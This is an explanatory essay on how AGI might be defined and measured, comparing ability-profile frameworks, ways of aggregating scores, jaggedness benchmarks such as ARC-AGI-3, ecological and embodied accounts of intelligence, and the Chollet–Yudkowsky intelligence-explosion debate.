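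The model psychologists use most, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and *g* at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it, according to Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). A psychologist who accepts the theory can therefore give someone both a profile and a meaningful total. AI researchers can use the two lower layers as a checklist without assuming that *g* exists in machines. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already pointed out that the broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI, such as reasoning, learning and perception. It also warned that, although tasks are clearly defined, an ability doesn't come with a list of the tasks that measure it.

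### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The paper's 33 authors include Schmidt and Marcus, who had disagreed in public that summer about AI's prospects in mathematics.

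| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
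| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond to a signal as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

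Each ability has narrower parts with their own points. Calculus, for example, is worth two of the ten points for mathematics, and avoiding invented facts is worth four of the ten for memory retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different totals.

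GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, so it couldn't learn from one day to the next. Companies work around this by putting long records into the text that a model reads before it answers, and they reduce invented facts by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They also object that rereading long records takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

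*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that a company can't pass by choosing the ones its model does well on. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system has to use its abilities unprompted or only when asked. Psychologists developed the list long before the current arguments about AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide for themselves how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight the results.

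In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. They were right, at least if current models still can't count what is in a picture as well as an educated adult can. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception test from November, no model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right.

### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also lists ten abilities, but a different set. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these at once. Legg, whose 2007 formula scored any agent's intelligence as a single number, is a co-author.

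They propose to evaluate a system in three stages:

1. Test it on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that nobody has published and that an independent group has checked.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

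The result is a profile in human percentiles. A system below the median person on any faculty would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. Percentiles are easier to interpret than Hendrycks and colleagues' points, because "70 out of 100" has no obvious meaning until someone tests people on the same questions.

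So far the framework is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles for three hypothetical systems but none for a real one, partly because there are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public contest to build the missing tests.

Google DeepMind's researchers also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. They want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often can't separate a model from its tools. They admit that this causes problems. A system that looks up the date of a battle shows that it can search, which is different from remembering. Giving the human volunteers a search engine makes the comparison fair, but it still doesn't test memory. Testing the whole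 system makes more sense for forecasting what AI can do at work, because an employer whose AI applies last week's correction has no reason to care whether the AI remembered it or looked it up in its notes.

### Adding up the scores

Ranking two systems still requires combining their scores, and which one ranks higher can depend on the method. Suppose system A scores 100 on three abilities and 20 on a fourth, while system B scores 70 on all four. The geometric mean in the table is the fourth root of the product of the four scores.

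| Method | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80 | 70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 67 | 70 | B |
| Lowest score | 20 | 70 | B |

The right method depends on the work. If a company has four separate kinds of task and each needs only one ability, the arithmetic mean is reasonable, because A's failures on the fourth kind don't affect its work on the others. But if a job has four steps, each needing a different ability, and the scores are the chances of getting each step right, A finishes the job 20% of the time and B 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

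If a person does the fourth step perfectly, A finishes every job and B finishes only 34% of them. A very uneven system can therefore be worse than another at working alone but far better at assisting a person, and no single ranking of A and B can express both facts.

The ranking also depends on how hard the tests are. If the fourth test were slightly easier, so that A scored 25 on it and B's score stayed the same, A's geometric mean would rise to 71, putting A ahead of B.

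Fourati applied this reasoning to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. He objects that an arithmetic mean lets excellence in one ability hide a complete failure in another, although abilities depend on one another and a system is often only as good as its weakest part. He uses a general formula for averages:

average = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

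The *s* values are the scores and *n* is the number of scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and lower values give more weight to low scores. As *p* approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

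Fourati calculates that GPT-5's score drops from 58% with the arithmetic mean to 16% with the geometric mean. (Hendrycks and colleagues give the arithmetic mean as 57%.) GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which would have made its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny positive number. The 16% reflects that choice more than it measures GPT-5's abilities. If he had used 1% instead, the result would have been about 39%.

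He also imagines a successor that scores 30% on storing memories and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean is three points higher, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. That increase may fairly reflect how much a little memory would help, or it may just reflect how sharply a geometric mean rises when one score moves up from zero. Fourati supports his measure by noting that his 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (10% to 18%). This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its makers chose to make it.

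Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They say their equal weights are one of many possible choices and point out that a system could score 90 while having a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The best evidence for describing AI with a profile is jaggedness, its mix of superhuman and poor performance on tasks that people find similarly hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test of jaggedness, and its questions are meant to be easy. In one, the test-taker sees several coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, the test-taker has to name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

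Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that each test a single skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from such a capable system. The finished exam has 544 questions, arranged in groups of four close variants of the same problem.

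The test covered 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, their average fell to 86%, ranging from about 80% to 92%. Some smaller models did far worse, and the lowest consistency score in the paper's charts was under 19%. Of all the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

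The fall from about 97% to 86% is less serious than it sounds, because requiring several correct answers lowers anyone's score. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61%. The result still matters for work that nobody checks, since a company that sends out a thousand invoices needs all of them to be right.

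The exam also can't measure how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already got wrong. It is better evidence of where models fail. For example, they sometimes miscount coffee mugs, even though they write proofs that hardly anyone can follow.

*HumanSightBench* finds similar weaknesses with harder pictures. Models scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting, and even those that did better overall scored low. No model came first on every visual ability. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, was worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving color.

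Jaggedness also appears within a single school subject. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared three models with 267 first-year physics students on 21 questions about motion as seen by different observers. On a question about combining velocities, Gemini 3 Flash was right almost every time, while GPT-5.2 always chose the same wrong option. Gemini 3 Flash also scored 97% overall, compared with 89% for the larger and supposedly better Gemini 3 Pro. A single physics score would hide how much results vary between questions, just as a single intelligence score hides the difference between physics and vision.

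### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI of this kind a "savant system", one that far exceeds people in some areas and falls well below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that she criticizes the usual picture, in which AI starts out narrow, reaches human level and then becomes superintelligent. Today's chatbots are too versatile to be narrow, but to behave like a normal person on ordinary tasks, they would need to lose some abilities as well as gain others. People who wait for an AI that resembles them as a sign that superintelligence is near may never see one.

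Someone who believes in a single scale can accept much of this. An AI could reach an overall human level with a very unhuman mix of skills, just as all hikers who reach a summit pass the three-quarter mark, whichever path they take. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit. They call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that it works unlike ours. Strangeness comes in degrees. An octopus's mind is stranger to us than a dog's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate, which an AI does not.

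Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, yet a program that had identified the object correctly now gives an absurd answer. Critics such as Marcus have taken this as proof that the program never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs respond consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

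They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, nor does a high IQ score show that it has broad ability. Both claims seem right, but a failure still matters when the task is part of the job, however intelligent the system is otherwise.

Their prediction is less convincing. They think savant systems are much more likely than an AI that outperforms people at virtually everything, because machines and brains work so differently. But a very uneven system can still be better than people at everything. If people score 100 on each of three abilities, an AI that scores 900, 400 and 110 is better at all three. The difference in design is a good reason to expect an uneven profile, but it gives no particular reason to expect the AI's weakest abilities to stay below human level. It does make it likely that by the time an AI matches people at everything, it will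 have been far ahead of them at many things for years.

### Whether the gaps will close together

Suppose human-level AI requires ten abilities, and each has an 80% chance of reaching the human level by 2030. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and each would need a 93% chance to make the overall chance even. If either all ten reach the human level by then or none do, the overall chance is 80%. A forecaster who gives each ability an 80% chance could therefore reasonably forecast either 11% or 80% for human-level AI.

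The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 70% chance that companies find a generally better way to train models. Each ability has a 95% chance of arriving by 2030 if they find one, and a 45% chance if they don't. Every ability still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of getting all ten is now 42%.

Progress so far also suggests that the abilities are partly linked. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' table improved, several by a lot, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve. Counting in *HumanSightBench* also lagged while overall scores rose.

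Another argument that jaggedness is temporary is that companies have only recently had reasons to work on some of these gaps. Customers weren't buying AI systems to count mugs, for example, so companies had little reason to improve that ability. Once a weakness loses a company sales or embarrasses it in public, its engineers will collect the data to fix it. This argument applies to weaknesses that someone has noticed and can test. It is less clear that it applies to learning on the job, because every company already wants AI systems that can do that.

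### Who chooses the list

The two lists of ten show how much a system's assessment depends on the choice of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count vision and hearing separately, so a model that can process neither images nor sound loses 20 points out of 100. Burnell and colleagues put both under perception, one of their ten faculties. Mathematics has ten points of its own in the first list but isn't a separate faculty in the second. Social cognition is a faculty in the second list but is spread across several abilities in the first. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, and one test of it counts how many circles a system can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds. Psychologists have good reason to time people on simple tasks, because people who are quick at them also tend to reason well, but nobody has shown that this is true of machines.

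The length of the list also affects the timing problem. If someone splits each of the ten abilities in two and carelessly gives each half the same independent 80% chance, the joint chance falls from 11% to about 1%, though nothing about AI has changed. The physics results suggest there is no natural place to stop splitting, because a model can be perfect on one question and very poor on the next.

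Both lists also take people as the standard. Burnell and colleagues expect AI to have abilities that don't fit their list, and note that some systems already perceive the world with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. People might score zero for that ability on a profile designed around machines. This is a fair criticism of the lists as measures of intelligence in general, but it isn't a problem for forecasts of human-level AI, which are by definition about what people can do.

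### People have uneven profiles too

Few people would meet a standard of being at least average at everything, so an AI that falls short on one ability out of ten is like most people in that respect. If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly high for mental tests, and scores followed the usual bell curve, about one person in eleven would be. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 describes an unusually proficient person, not a typical graduate.

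People also have blind spots on easy questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested volunteers twice on the same simple everyday reasoning problems. Their accuracy on the two tests had a correlation of 0.60, and those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong the second time. Carelessness and guessing can't fully explain these repeated mistakes.

But people's weaknesses differ, so a firm whose best salesperson can't do arithmetic can hire a bookkeeper. A thousand copies of one AI model all have the same weakness, and the same study found that language models from different developers also tended to fail on the same questions. For 62% of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, every model answered wrongly. A company could get round GPT-5.2's trouble with velocities by asking Gemini 3 Flash, but it would have to ask a person most of the counting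 questions.

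## Intelligence as fit with an environment

On the ecological account, intelligence is how well an agent's abilities fit the physical and social surroundings in which it acts. Supporters of this account think a profile of abilities is always an incomplete description because it covers only the agent, and the same ability can be excellent in one place and useless in another. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home across bare sand by tracking how far and in which directions they have walked. In a forest full of obstacles, an animal does better by remembering landmarks.

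Psychologists, biologists and social scientists have contributed to the ecological account, and their claims differ in strength. Some claim only that we should judge a way of making decisions in relation to the environment where people use it. Others claim that no computer program could have general intelligence. A reader can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

### When knowing less helps

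Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would match all human work within twenty years. In 1990, in the best-known image of the ecological account, he compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task and its surroundings, and the other is the agent's limited ability to compute, so explaining the behavior requires studying both.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues built a research program on this idea, which they call ecological rationality. They look for simple rules that people use, then work out where each one succeeds. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two cities can use the recognition heuristic and guess that it is the larger one. In one of their studies, 62% of a group of American students knew that San Diego has more people than San Antonio. Every student in a German group got it right, probably because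 many had never heard of San Antonio.

Suppose a visitor takes a quiz on which city is larger in every pair of ten cities, which makes 45 questions. The visitor recognizes five of the cities. When the visitor recognizes only one city in a pair, that city is the larger one 80% of the time. When the visitor recognizes both, general knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time, and when the visitor recognizes neither, guessing is right 50% of the time.

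| Cities the visitor recognizes | Questions | Share right | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Both | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| **Total** | **45** | **69%** | **31** |

A local who has heard of all ten cities can't use the rule. If the local's general knowledge is also right 60% of the time, the local gets 27 answers right, fewer than the visitor.

The result reverses if the quiz asks which city gets more rain. Fame has little to do with rain, so the recognition rule is right only half the time, and the visitor's total falls to between 23 and 24. In this example, the visitor wins only if recognition points to the right city more than 64% of the time. Gigerenzer's point is that a simple rule works where the environment has the structure the rule relies on, and anyone can check whether it has that structure.

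None of this counts against general intelligence. A quiz player who noticed that recognition helps with questions about size but not about rain would beat both the visitor and the local, and noticing such differences is a general ability.

### Affordances and living bodies

The psychologist James Gibson invented the word "affordance" for what surroundings offer an agent, whether good or bad. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives the examples of a step, which affords climbing, and a locked door, which prevents entry. An affordance depends on the agent as well as the object, since a step that an adult can climb may be too high for a baby. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren found that short and tall people alike judged a step climbable until its height reached about 88% of their leg length.

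Supporters of embodied accounts hold that a mind's abilities depend on the body it controls. Enactivists add that the body has to be alive. They build on work by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as systems that constantly make and repair themselves. A bacterium falls apart without food, so food matters to it, whereas a thermostat's survival doesn't depend on the room temperature it maintains. Jaeger (2023) applies this contrast to AI, arguing that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, while programs get their goals from people.

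### Whether a program can improvise

Roli, a computer scientist, and Jaeger and Kauffman, both biologists, combine affordances with the idea of a self-maintaining body to argue that no algorithm can reach AGI. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires an agent to choose its own goals and to improvise when a situation is unclear.
2. To improvise, an agent must notice new affordances, such as a new use for a familiar object.
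3. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
4. An algorithm can only deduce things from the categories it started with, or combine those categories.
5. An algorithm has no needs, so nothing in its surroundings matters to it more than anything else.
6. An algorithm therefore can't find new affordances as organisms do, and can't have general intelligence.

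Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. It can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and a person could crack coconuts on its corners. You can't infer from its use as a paperweight that it can crack coconuts. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has no other tool. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But they see no way for the robot to know that these properties matter and that the block's ability to move left does not. It also can't tell whether it is making progress, because it gets no reward until the coconut opens.

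The fourth premise is the weakest. Programmers decide which symbols a program works with, but that doesn't limit the program to ideas they have thought of. Writers of English use 26 letters, and no one could have listed all their books in advance. Similarly, a language model with a fixed vocabulary can produce the sentence "crack the coconut on the corner of the engine block". The model also doesn't need a complete list of an object's uses to find one that works.

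Roli and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, replying that a deep-learning program's categories are implicit in its training and that its designers decide what counts as success. They are right about who sets the goal, but their reply doesn't show that a program can't find a new way to reach it. They also claim that a program's actions never come from its own internal history. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that a language model has such a history in the gigabytes of numbers it learned during training.

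To support their case, Roli and colleagues compare mathematical discovery to stumbling around a dark room until you find the light switch, and they hold that the moment of insight "is not algorithmic". But programs on ordinary computers have now found several proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI mentioned in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This was an old question about whether, in any network that stays connected when you cut any single link, you can choose loops that use every link exactly twice.

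Roli and colleagues could reply that the programs only mimic insight. But they accept that it may be impossible to tell a good enough imitation from the real thing by experiment, and call this objection "quite serious". They also allow that algorithms may achieve impressive and fairly general abilities without becoming what they call true AGI. So even if their argument were sound, it wouldn't rule out high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task but not to want anything.

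### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether programs can work out what matters in unfamiliar surroundings. François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 simple video games, 25 of them public, played on a grid of colored squares (*Schema*, 2026). The player gets no instructions and has to discover both how the game works and how to win (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

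The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the benchmark compares an AI with the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time. The AI's score on a level is the ratio of that person's number of actions to its own, squared. If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An AI that needs fewer actions than the person gets no extra credit. People solved every game, while every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

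The early failures were much like those Roli and colleagues might have predicted, because the models seemed unable to go beyond categories they already had. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a ball.

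Less than six months later, they could. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on non-public games in September in the standard test setup and 99.9% in another. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It did so by writing down each game's rules in a shorthand it had invented, so it was evidently not confined to categories someone had given it.

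Some of the rise in scores may come from training on similar games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, far above earlier models, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a smaller improvement on a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. The games' designers also chose the goals, so a model has to discover a goal but not choose one. The results therefore count heavily against the claim that programs can't find new affordances, but they don't test the claim about needs.

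The same games also provide some of the best evidence for the ecological account, because a model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the game. The table gives three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's setup, which kept the reasoning and summarized older material | 38.3% |
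| Schema, which had the model write the game's rules as a program, test them and plan with them | 95.4% |

The 38.3% comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema's score is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning time to rerun the games that had gone badly and kept the better result. Even so, the same unchanged model went from failing most of the test to nearly completing it.

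Such a harness can also contain most of the intelligence. The Decoder's report on the launch describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness. Like the ant's method of navigation, the harness fitted one setting and was useless in another. Chollet would exclude harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allow general settings that every customer can use. That seems fair, though the score then measures the model and its harness together.

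### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that because intelligence depends on its situation, an AI could not rapidly make itself far more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The argument goes roughly like this:

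1. Every intelligence is specialized for certain problems, so there is no such thing as general intelligence.
2. A mind develops only together with a body, an upbringing and a culture.
3. What people achieve depends mainly on their surroundings, since even those with very high IQs don't gain extraordinary power.
4. Civilization has long been improving the tools it uses to improve itself, and progress has been roughly linear because each advance runs into new bottlenecks.
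5. Better AI would join this process and would not set off an explosion.

In support of the first step, Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over every possible problem, no method does better than chance. Yudkowsky's reply is that most possible problems have no pattern at all, and the real world does. His example is an 18th-century rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at

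(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a coin's chance of landing heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). After 72 heads and 26 tails, the estimate is 73/100, or 73%. Someone who always says 73% would do slightly better with this coin, having been right from the first toss. But if the next coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the rule will adjust and that person will still say 73%. The rule works for nearly all coins, though it isn't the best for any particular one. An ability can be general in this useful sense without working in every conceivable world.

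Chollet supports the second step with reports that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky answers that children have nearly always grown up among adults, so evolution did not select for brains that could manage alone. An engineer might still be able to build a mind that could. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in three days by playing only against itself, with no human games to study, and surpassed everything people had learned about it. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a mind always needs a culture, but Go, unlike most jobs, has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly.

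The third step relies on a small sample of minds. People's brains are all very similar, so we can infer little about a much more capable system from the limited power of geniuses. As Yudkowsky points out, someone who studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would never have predicted a Moon landing.

Bottlenecks are the strongest part of Chollet's case. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially, but broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, which he blames on bureaucracy. How much a bottleneck matters depends on the work. Even if a system designs a drug in an hour, it takes years to find out how the drug affects patients. AI research takes place mostly inside computers, where software can act quickly and get the results, and its main bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Chollet's view of intelligence therefore leaves open whether an intelligence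 explosion is possible, and raises the same question that divides Erdil and Kokotajlo, which is how far better researchers can make up for limited computing power.

### Culture and institutions

A person's environment also includes other people and what earlier generations developed. An engineer who designs a bridge relies on mathematics, building codes and steel suppliers that took centuries to develop. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that AI models are inherited aids of this kind and that it is a mistake to see them as early versions of an intelligent agent.

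They compare the models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, which a company can use without knowing about the mines or farms behind it. A language model condenses a vast amount of writing in a similarly useful and imperfect way. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval". He and Farrell restated the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* and called it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

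Farrell and colleagues are right about where the models' knowledge comes from. They see no reason in principle why an artificial agent could not investigate the world and revise its beliefs as people do, but in 2025 they thought that all such systems were very far from human abilities. They also expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or completely new. GPT-6 Astra's performance in unfamiliar games and the new mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with that expectation.

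Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, as many as one person works in about 440 years. Work by such a large group fits the social view that groups and institutions account for much of what we call intelligence. Farrell and colleagues had suggested that "society-like" collections of models might help to solve complex problems. But the agents were machines, which weakens the social view as a reason to think AI will always need people to supply new ideas.

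How much the agents depended on people is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Either way, the agents also relied on generations of published mathematics, as any mathematician does. A system can be both a product of human culture and a capable agent, as educated people are.

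A large group doesn't necessarily perform better than one person. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Those people could share their thinking only in writing, whereas copies of an AI model may be able to coordinate much more closely. A group's ability thus depends on its organization as well as its members, so a test of one model working alone can't measure what a group of models could do.

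*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) criticizes most definitions of AGI for overlooking this. Definitions usually treat intelligence as a property of an individual, and benchmarks usually test one system by itself. The paper also argues that calling behavior "intelligent" both describes it and expresses approval, as calling a body "healthy" does, so every definition depends on someone's values. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which leaves out raising one's own children. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, which makes physical skill essential.

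They also question the assumption that intelligence is only a means to whatever goals an agent has. We could instead require an intelligent machine to judge which goals are worth pursuing and to object to bad ones. Roli and colleagues likewise think that true AGI would choose its own goals, but warn that people might be unable to control it. Whether anyone should build such a machine is a question of values. People's values also influence which definition they choose, but when machines will meet a given definition is a factual question. Someone who thinks HLMI is the wrong thing to aim for can still forecast when it will arrive.

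### Changing the surroundings

Software has done extremely well at mathematics and programming, which would be surprising if intelligence depended on having a living body. A supporter of embodied accounts could reply that the models learned about space, force and motion from texts written by people with bodies. That is plausible, but it means that a system can benefit from other people's bodily experience without having a body itself.

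People can also change the surroundings to suit the machine. Shops put a barcode on every product, which a cheap scanner can read, because this was easier than teaching a machine to recognize thousands of products, including crushed boxes and new designs. The scanner now does part of a cashier's job without having become more intelligent. In the same way, a company could write down the unwritten rules of its office for AI agents. Schema is a small example of how much a change in surroundings can do. But someone has to pay for such changes, and they help only with the work they were meant for.

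This flexibility makes the ecological account harder to test. If an AI fails at a hospital, a supporter can blame poor fit, and if it succeeds after the hospital changes its records system, the supporter can credit better fit. Because the account can explain either result equally well, it doesn't predict which one will occur. Fit is also a poor basis for ranking, since every surviving species has it. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest comparing more specific qualities instead, such as how efficient or innovative an agent is, or how dangerous it is to others.

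We can avoid this problem by measuring fit before seeing the result. Warren's 88% figure lets you predict which steps a person will consider climbable, and the quiz player can check how often recognition works before relying on it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues favor studying intelligence in real social settings, but concede that this may make it harder to measure and to compare between settings. A figure like Warren's for an AI agent in a law firm would have to account for the firm's files, its software, the colleagues who check the agent's work and the clients who depend on it, and it could change whenever any of these changed.

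## What a broader account changes in judging the forecasts

The profile account and the ecological account disagree about what intelligence is, but critics of AI forecasts can draw much the same argument from both:

1. People who expect human-level AI soon and people who expect it late both speak of one human level.
2. Intelligence has no such level, because it consists of many abilities whose value depends on the surroundings.
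3. A single arrival date is therefore misleading.
4. Hopes and fears about AI are misleading too if they treat intelligence as a general power to achieve anything.

The second premise weakens the forecasts less than it seems to, but the fourth step is a problem for almost everyone in the debate.

### Whether both camps assume one level

Slogans such as "AGI by 2030" treat AGI as something that will either exist on a given day or not, and so does the forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, which makes the opposite prediction. The more careful forecasts behind such headlines already split the question up. Kokotajlo and Lifland give separate dates for three milestones, and the researcher surveys include separate questions about tasks and occupations.

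Some businesses have also stopped relying on a single level. The newsletter writer natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, reports that Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract on April 27, 2026. The original deal let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. The new one replaces that clause with a fixed date in 2032, which isn't open to interpretation.

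### A threshold without a scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the phrase "human-level" for three reasons. People revise the standard whenever a machine meets it, nobody knows how to weigh one ability against another, and using humans as the standard is hard to justify when apes presumably have general intelligence too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human" doesn't name a fixed standard. It concludes that human-level intelligence is only a "sociological comparison" and can't define AGI.

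People often forecast comparisons. Whether a runner will break the world record depends on what other runners have done, and anyone can still put a probability on it. A forecaster of human-level AI only has to say which people and which tasks the comparison covers.

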